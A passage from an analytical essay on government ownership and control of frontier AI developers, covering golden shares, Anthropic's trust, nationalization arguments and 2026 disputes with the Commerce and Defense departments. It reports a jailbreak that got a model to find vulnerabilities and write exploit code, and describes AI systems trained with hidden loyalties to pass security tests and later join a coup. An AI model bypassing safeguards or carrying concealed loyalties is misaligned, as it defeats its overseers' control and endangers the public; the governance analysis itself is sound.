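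Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Altman also consulted, has proposed a far larger measure, a 50% levy on the leading AI companies, payable in voting shares. In a company with one vote per share, that would give the public owner half of the votes. It could block anything that needed a majority and, with a few allies, replace the whole board. This would give it control over training as well as release, but a single transfer of that size is closer to an abrupt takeover than to gradual influence.

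The same levy would achieve much less at a company structured like Anthropic. Anthropic's ordinary shares together carry 49.9 percent of general votes, so half of them would carry about 25 percent, and their holders could not remove the directors whom the company's trust appoints. To achieve as much there, a law would also have to override the special shares. Only Congress can impose such a levy, and Trump could veto it.

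### Rights that do not follow the money

A golden share lets its holder veto particular company decisions, though it often has little or no financial value. Bostrom treats a government's golden share as a possible form of soft nationalization. The Trump administration obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. Without the president's consent, US Steel cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production abroad or cut the promised investment. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary reportedly told it that the government would use the share to block the plan.

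Chinese state investors have used small stakes in a similar way, taking about 1% of certain subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. At the ByteDance subsidiary, the stake came with one of three board seats. These stakes mainly help officials supervise online content. A government can gain a lot of influence this way for very little money, although Beijing's other powers over the companies make it hard to tell how much the shares themselves add.

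At OpenAI the special rights belong to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. After the October 2025 reorganisation it held about 26% of the operating company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can require the company to hold back a model. These formal powers are stronger than any the US government has. But at the time of the reorganisation the Foundation's board and the company's board consisted largely of the same people, who would mostly have had to overrule themselves. The old nonprofit board had similar formal power in 2023, and its attempt to remove Altman failed. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, which could bring a new charter, as Anthropic's did.

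Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the clearest attempt to build up board control in stages. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its special shares, called Class T, gave it the power to elect a "gradually increasing number" of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 it could elect four of the seven, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But one of those four seats was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, short of a majority, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

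Under the listing terms, the trust can remove as well as elect its directors, and the founders' special share decides who fills the other seats. A majority of the seven founders directs that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they cannot agree, the share follows the split in the public's votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This sensibly keeps a quarrel among the founders from leaving the decisive share unused. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

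The trust's influence could therefore grow again as founders leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company at that point, but concludes that until then the founders and employees, whom it is supposed to check, can overrule it if they act together. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't know exactly how the trust could end.

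Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. In late October, one of the five seats was empty, and the other four belonged to a global health executive, a national security specialist, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a physicist who advises the government on security. They would need good technical advice to judge a dangerous model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can choose directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

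### One dangerous model, three kinds of share

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has finished a model whose release would add $40 billion to its value. Officials think there is a 2% chance that the release would enable an attack costing the public $5 trillion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 trillion, or $100 billion, so the release would leave the country worse off. Shareholders would still gain from it because they would bear little of the loss. The government's options depend on the size of its shareholding.

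With a 5% non-voting stake, the government can only complain or sell as an owner. The release would add $2 billion to the value of its holding, which gives whoever manages the fund a small reason to favour the release. Anthropic has already put a stake of this kind, 846.8 million non-voting shares or about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund rather than giving it to the government. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October that the company had yet to explain how the fund would be governed.

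A 10% voting stake would not let the government block the release directly, because shareholders do not normally vote on product releases. The government would have to campaign for new directors who opposed the release. If holders of 80% of the votes took part, it would need just over 40 points to win. It would have 10 and need more than 30 of the other 70, or about 43% of the votes held by investors who expect to profit from the release. At a company with Anthropic's structure the campaign would be hopeless, because 10% of the ordinary shares carry only about 5% of the general votes and the founders can outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined. If the government had promised to vote with the board, as it did at Intel, it could hardly start the campaign.

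With a golden share, the government could block the release of such models if release is on the list of decisions that need its consent. It would need no allies and little money. Copying the US Steel terms would not help, because they cover factories, jobs and the head office. The terms would have to define which models count, require the company to report them in time, and specify who settles disputes over whether a model is covered. Even then, the company could still use a vetoed model internally, and the breach of Hugging Face in May came from an unreleased model under test.

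### When events outrun the board

Most shareholders vote once a year. If the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, keeps doubling every 5.5 months, it will grow to about four and a half times its current length between annual meetings. Special meetings can happen sooner, but Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires at least ten days' notice, and winning over other investors usually takes much longer. A shareholder with a majority of the votes can sometimes act in writing without a meeting, but no government has a majority in a leading American developer.

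Shareholders also cannot inspect an unreleased model, order engineers to stop a training run or recall copied weights. Within minutes, they can only sell their shares, which passes their votes to a buyer who is probably less worried.

Directors can move faster because they can meet by telephone within hours, but they still depend on executives to tell them when something has happened. At Anthropic, a safety and risk committee would presumably hear first. Its two members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the directors sided with management against the trust, the trustees would have to meet, replace directors and wait for the new board to instruct the chief executive. That could be quick enough to settle a dispute over next quarter's product, but probably not to deal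 with a model that improves its successor within days.

Bostrom accepts much of this. The paper argues that in a fast takeoff, new regulations would arrive too late, and the outcome would depend on the judgment of the few people in key positions, much as a battle depends on commanders in the field. It suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials posted inside the company, or an oversight board that watches the company continuously. None of these requires the government to own shares.

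A golden share works better than the other holdings when events move quickly, because a model that needs the government's consent stays unreleased until officials give it. With a voting stake, the release goes ahead if officials are slow to react. But a golden share covers only the decisions it lists, so the company has no reason to wait for consent before starting a training run that isn't listed.

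## Should a government take over AI development outright?

A government that ran an AI developer itself could stop a training run, lock up the weights, cancel a release and choose the users, all on the same day, without having listed in advance which decisions need its consent. This power appeals to people who think gradual influence is too weak and alarms those who think governments are already too powerful.

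A government could take over AI development without soldiers, by buying a company, merging several through defence contracts, or commandeering the computers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control how essential materials, services and facilities are distributed. A president who directed most of the country's computing power to a government project could leave nobody else able to train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalization without the government owning a company, although a president probably could not do it without Congress or the courts.

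### The case from national security

The best-known forecast of a government takeover is in *IV. The Project*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected US officials to grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government AGI project to be running by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the legal arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than a seizure.

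He offers this mainly as a prediction, arguing from precedent that governments do far too little for years and then a great deal at once. In early 2020 many officials played down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. With the atomic bomb, officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and an American committee ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was feasible. The full effort began in December 1941.

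Aschenbrenner also thinks a government project would be better than the alternatives, partly because of the chain of command. He argues that superintelligence would be a military weapon, perhaps strong enough for a chief executive to overthrow the government, and that nobody would let a chief executive command nuclear missiles. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments. But the special governance structures of AI laboratories, he writes, collapsed the first time they were tested, which is a fair description of what happened to OpenAI's board in 2023.

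Supporters of a takeover also cite espionage. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could stop a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its weights. The company would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres, and only a state can supply some of these. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, calling every frontier laboratory "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", or infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders can't check that. Even if it is true, it is a reason for the government to guard the laboratories, which it could do without running them.

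The argument that most directly favors takeover over regulation is about speed. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests of whether the latest system behaves as intended are ambiguous, the next system might go badly wrong, and there are intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone must decide immediately, with poor information, whether to delay the next training run by three months. An agency that spends years writing safety standards could not make that decision in time. Aschenbrenner is not very confident that a government would decide well, and he accepts that regulation may be enough if AI develops more slowly.

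If the state is going to step in anyway, it should do so early. Officials would then have a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build a working organisation, instead of taking over halfway through an intelligence explosion, after the model weights have been stolen.

### How the forecast compares with events

The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has begun but not ended. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his predictions as of 21 May 2026, rated most of those about technology and infrastructure as correct or on track, but most of the political ones as neither. Washington has done a good deal since then.

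| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027 | Largely right. Between June and October the government set up early testing, restricted two models by export order and created a task force. |
| The laboratories merge into a national effort | No. Anthropic has just listed its own shares and still competes with OpenAI and Google. |
| Congress appropriates trillions | No. Private investors are paying for the expansion. |
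| Democracies pool their work in a coalition | No such coalition exists. |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | No sign of it, though Anthropic has placed some engineers inside the NSA. |

The forecast holds up well if it means only that the security agencies would become deeply involved, but badly if it means a single project under government command. Aschenbrenner also expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems hacking on their own, to prompt the project. In 2026 models under test did reach external computer systems, and officials responded with pledges, audits and early access. That counts against his view that a government project would be the "only plausible" response, although a worse incident might still lead to one.

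In a dispute with Anthropic early in the year, however, the Defense Department threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, which *Fortune*, as quoted on SoylentNews, likened to "a sort of soft nationalization". Sam Altman then said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

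*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the premise that governments nationalize technologies because they matter to the military. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments buy these things rather than take over their production, and often aren't the largest customer. Nationalizing them would cost a lot, and states have kept their secrets and their military lead without it. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons than the internet. He expects the state to keep the military uses and companies to pursue the civilian ones later, as happened with nuclear power. That division may be harder to draw for AI, because the same model can write a company's software and find security holes in a foreign network.

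### Would a state always step in?

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from theory in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. People who cite this claim tend to omit the condition that officials must first believe takeoff is near. Bostrom leaves open whether officials would identify the leading project in time.

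The claim is still untested. No government has nationalized a frontier developer, but none has publicly concluded that one is about to take off. The American experience of 2026 suggests that a fair amount of alarm, short of that conclusion, does not lead to seizure. The claim is also in tension with Bostrom's later proposal for open global investment, which relies on pledges and treaties to protect companies from expropriation. If the 2014 prediction is right, governments would be most tempted to break those promises as takeoff approached, when foreign investors would most need them.

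The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about the same chapter, similarly thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with taking everyone else's. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in the value of AI research, which might take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% before anybody reacted.

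*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the philosopher Will MacAskill's research group Forethought, explains both predictions. It points out that a state begins with far more force than any company on its soil. The state can also watch the company and, once the company looks dangerously powerful, take control or threaten to. A private company is therefore less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world.

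This depends on the state watching closely enough to act while it is still stronger than the company, but American officials usually see a model only shortly before release. Forethought also accepts an uncomfortable implication of the argument, which is that nobody can step in on a state the way a state can step in on a company. Foreign governments could threaten war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, but those are much blunter tools.

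### If the first project ended up governing the world

Forethought's main argument starts with the choice of whose instructions the first AGI follows and what principles it obeys. By default, the governing board of the project that builds it would have the final say. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly all of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project could still hand power back, but nobody could make it do so, and its internal rules would have become something like a constitution for the world.

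Company rules would be a poor way to govern political power, because lawyers wrote them to protect investors and nobody has tested them for that purpose. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AGI worked. Even if the rules held, the people in charge would be the largest shareholders, or at Anthropic the founders. Forethought also expects a government to intervene in a private project eventually, and it would prefer a planned government project to one that officials set up in a hurry without allies.

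It therefore prefers a project that several democratic governments run together under an explicitly interim agreement. The members would have to renegotiate the agreement after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did with their first agreements. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, since otherwise they would have strong reasons to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

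The least comfortable part of the project is that it would leave out most of the world. Forethought thinks that the United States would refuse to share power with every country and might proceed alone if pressed to do so. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Finally, it argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This argument uses the number of voters to measure how many moral outlooks have a say. It will not comfort the roughly seven billion people outside the project, who would depend on assurances that the project could break.

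Forethought holds these views weakly. The note is unfinished, and its author does not plan to continue this line of research. It claims only that the possibility of a world government makes such features more attractive.

### Taking the companies for the public

Other advocates of public ownership worry less about superintelligence than about who profits from AI and who directs it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (who is not connected with the senator's plan) propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. They would split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side, as it does the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or power utilities. The models could then be open to inspection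 and free of advertisers' influence. The public would decide how much training was worth its cost, instead of paying for several companies to duplicate one another's work. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though on a much smaller scale.

Schneier and Sanders's plan applies only to a company that has failed, and three months after they published it, investors bought heavily into Anthropic's listing. The condition matters because a failed company is cheap and its researchers have fewer other offers. The plan would cut pay to civil-service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave, so a thriving laboratory would risk losing researchers to well-funded rivals. Writing in June about *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they shared the senator's fear of concentrated power but rejected his proposal to take half of the companies' stock.

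The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalize AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a handful of oligarchs should not hold, and cites the industry's own words as evidence. By his account, a bill that Anthropic drafted would have regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A senior Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Either the people making such forecasts believe them, in which case it is reckless to leave them in charge, or they are using the forecasts to sell shares.

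Three days later, Ackerman clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get no bailout, and the subtitle suggests giving them $20 and bus fare. A confiscation on those terms would almost certainly fail in court because of the constitutional right to compensation. Politically, the proposal conflicts with Ackerman's own objection that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, since a federal seizure would hand the models to that same state. Government ownership would bring democratic control only if Congress and the courts also kept the agencies that use the models in check.

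### The danger of a seizure from inside

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why those checks might fail. People who wanted to seize a state have always needed soldiers to march, officials to pass on orders and engineers to keep the power on, and any of these helpers could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state without them, including an established democracy.

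The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace the people a leader would otherwise have to win over. A head of state or military commander could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only that leader. The people who build the systems could more subtly train a hidden loyalty into them. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and serve normally for years before taking part in a coup. A small group might also keep the best systems to itself. With sole use of AI that far outperforms people at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, the group could gather power until nobody could resist.

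A company's chief executive could attempt any of this, so the argument gives no reason to leave the companies alone. But it seriously weakens Aschenbrenner's case for the chain of command, which rests partly on generals who refuse illegal orders. If AI systems do the generals' work, they will refuse only if somebody has trained them to. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem in companies, noting in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a president with a government project.

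MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), treat a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. They want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to frontier AI spread among many parties. A national project that gathers the computers, researchers and best models in one place does the opposite.

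### One Western project or several?

Nationalizing developers and merging them are separate steps. A government could own three laboratories and keep them in competition, and a private monopoly could emerge without government involvement. But most takeover plans combine the two. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines the merger.

They find that a merger would concentrate power in several ways. It would remove rival laboratories, which have the expertise and motive to expose a competitor's misconduct. Competition pushes companies to sell their best systems widely and cheaply, whereas a single project could keep the best for itself. A president could also be much closer to one project than to each of five. A careful government could try to offset this, for instance by letting private firms adapt and sell the project's models.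 But it could later reverse that policy, while competing companies have to sell their models to stay in business.

The supposed benefits look uncertain. A single project would end the race among Western laboratories, but regulation could slow that race too, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer. Pooling computers could widen the lead over China and so allow time to pause at a dangerous moment. But it could also prompt China to pool its own computers, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, and the new bureaucracy might cancel out the gain. A single project would have fewer sites to protect and more money for security, but it would be a more tempting target, and a big enough one would have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate laboratories had.

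Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear but "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They would change their minds if it turned out that the government could secure one laboratory but not several, that it could not regulate the race, or that China could not respond. The answer also depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which they put below 10%. A reader who thinks it is much higher will care more about ending the race and less about who ends up in charge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that merging would make a later halt easier, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. But it also argues that a US national project could fail in many ways, a lot of them catastrophic.

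They also deny that a merger is bound to happen. Suppose that training a frontier system costs $100 billion and that such systems earn $250 billion in total. Two companies that split the revenue would each take in $125 billion and cover their costs, so rising costs alone need not leave only one company. National security need not force a merger either, because a government can get heavily involved through contracts and partnerships, which is roughly what has happened since.

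### Several governments, fixed votes and a deadline

Forethought's multilateral project is partly meant to address the fear of a coup. If one member government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it, provided they had real control over the project rather than just representation. Its voting rules are meant to keep working even if a country creates millions of digital citizens overnight.

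Suppose three member countries have 300 million, 100 million and 100 million people. With one vote per person, they hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the votes. If one of the smaller countries created 900 million digital citizens, it would have a billion of the 1.4 billion people and 71% of the votes. Fixing the vote shares at the start prevents this. One vote per country would also prevent it, but would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of Americans, which the US would never accept. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares may come to differ greatly from actual population shares, which is one more reason to renegotiate them.

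Fixed voting shares don't provide a check by themselves. With 60% of the votes, the largest member in the example wins every simple-majority vote, so it would control the multilateral project alone. If decisions needed two thirds, it would have to win over at least one of its two partners. A reply to the coup argument therefore depends less on how the votes are divided than on how many are required to change what the system obeys.

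Votes also matter only while members respect them. If all the data centres stood in one country, its government could ignore a vote it had lost. Bostrom's idea of splitting cryptographic keys among countries would help. The time limit has a similar weakness, because it is one of the checks and balances that a centralized project might ignore. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from doing so "once it has huge amounts of power". The limit would work well if the explosion turned out slow, but would be least reliable in the scenario for which Forethought designed it. Even so, several governments with a blocking vote and some physical control are clearly harder to capture than one.

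### Does the objection reach gradual influence too?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 that "hard" nationalization, through ownership, and "soft" nationalization, through equity stakes and partnerships, share the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He says each stake or partnership gives officials another way to press a company, and with AI they could press it over its models' answers. His examples are the golden share in US Steel and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. He also expects companies to focus on pleasing officials and shutting out newcomers, as airlines did when a federal board set their routes and fares.

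Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks likewise warned against both government stakes and nationalization, Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, agrees that stakes, procurement and vetoes are a form of nationalization and says it "has already begun", but is much less troubled by it. Kalash thinks a small non-voting stake could give the public a share of the gains and the companies badly needed legitimacy. But small stakes can grow. Trump said of the government's holding in Intel that he "should have asked for more", according to Dolan in *Automatic for the people?*.

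Thierer is right that political pressure does not require ownership, since the commission in the broadcasting case owns none of the stations it threatened. Gradual influence may even be worse than a takeover when it comes to censorship and favouritism, because an official can apply pressure in a telephone call that leaves no record, while a takeover would at least make the government answerable for the models' output.

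The coup argument depends on a small group having sole use of the strongest systems and on outsiders being unable to notice. Gradual influence normally leaves several developers with their own boards, staff and customers. Anthropic could refuse when the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, but the head of a government laboratory who refused the same request could be replaced.

Some steps on the gradual route lead towards the same danger, however. Classified tests and review by a single intelligence agency give a few officials early use of every developer's best models while keeping most other people from examining them. Outside auditors and reports to Congress, by contrast, put more people in a position to find a hidden loyalty. If the officials could also delay release, they would have much of the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, and over all the leading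 laboratories at once. They would have gained it without a vote, whereas a merger that needed trillions of dollars would have to go through Congress.

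## What has happened when authorities acted abruptly?

No government has seized a frontier developer, so the nearest evidence comes from smaller actions against AI companies between 2023 and 2026, and from three older episodes in which the United States took over an industry or changed who ran it. In each case it matters who acted, under what legal power, what followed, who was in charge in the meantime, and how much control the authority ended up with.

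### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

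Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security, the department has done this fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) pointed out that nobody had applied export law to the mere use of an AI model before. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. A single department could therefore act within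 three days of a launch.

The evidence behind the order is in dispute, and most of what is public comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration.

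If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Officials could still reasonably have worried about what else it might open up, since Anthropic thought someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. The two sides disagreed about how bad a bypass has to be before a government should withdraw a product, and no agreed scale existed. Anthropic has since proposed one, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it.

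On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

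Anthropic's managers ran the company throughout, and its other models stayed online. The only unsettled question was what Anthropic had to do to get its two models back. The Commerce Department could refuse to allow their return but had published no test for approving it, so the company and the department had to work out the conditions as they went along. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty in the industry and among allied countries that had lost some of their cyber capabilities along with the models.

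The government obtained four commitments from Anthropic. The company will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and its engineers will help test them. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share reports on misuse before publishing them. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and it will work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. None of this gives officials a veto over a release or a say in training. Bove describes the result as a return to the earlier status quo and a fragile truce.

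The order probably mattered more for its effect on later requests. Officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and Amodei, its chief executive, had resisted. In the last full week of June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, and the executive order of 2 June was already pushing companies towards early testing. Still, a company that has just watched a rival lose two products in an evening will think harder before refusing an informal request. An abrupt act can therefore strengthen gradual influence without transferring control of any company.

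### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with a different department over how the military could use Claude. American defence agencies had used its models since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

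According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare its services essential and compel it to provide them without the limits. It is hard to see how a company could be both a security risk and essential, and the judge later treated this as a sign that the security concern was not genuine.

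Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that relied on it had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He did not sign the formal designation until 3 March, and it reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

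Hegseth based the designation, the first ever given to an American company, on two laws. A 2010 law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued on 9 March both there and in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin took the case over the 2010 law.

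The two courts disagreed. On 26 March, Lin blocked the 2010 designation and the wider ban. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the 2018 designation while they considered it. They weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. So from April the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, but other agencies could keep buying from it.

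In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the time of the judgment, the government had also conceded that Anthropic has no secret access to models running in classified systems. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the 2018 designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so that a defence system might "fail to engage". The majority attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks rather than to Anthropic's public statements.

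These findings can be reconciled, because a developer that cannot change a model once it is installed can still decide how the next one will behave. But that is true of every developer, and the government had accepted in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to any AI company that insists on conditions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

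Both cases were still open in the autumn. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such petitions rarely succeed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. In California, Lin's permanent injunction stands. The government's appeal against her March order, which it had paused to wait for the D.C. Circuit, was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department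 of War*.

Anthropic kept control of itself throughout. The Pentagon already had practical control of the copies of Claude it used, because Anthropic could neither see what the military typed into them nor switch them off, so the contract's limits were only promises by the user. Contractors, however, could not get a clear answer about the ban. Their trade associations told the court that contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that there was no guidance on products Claude had helped to build. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked what the ban meant for them.

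The Pentagon did not get the unrestricted use of Claude that Hegseth wanted, and in November the two limits were still in place. On the 20th, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article, citing CNBC, reports that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. If the September ruling survives, Hegseth may have gained a credible threat against other AI suppliers. That would matter a good deal for control over permitted uses, but it would give him no say over training or the weights.

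### Five days at OpenAI

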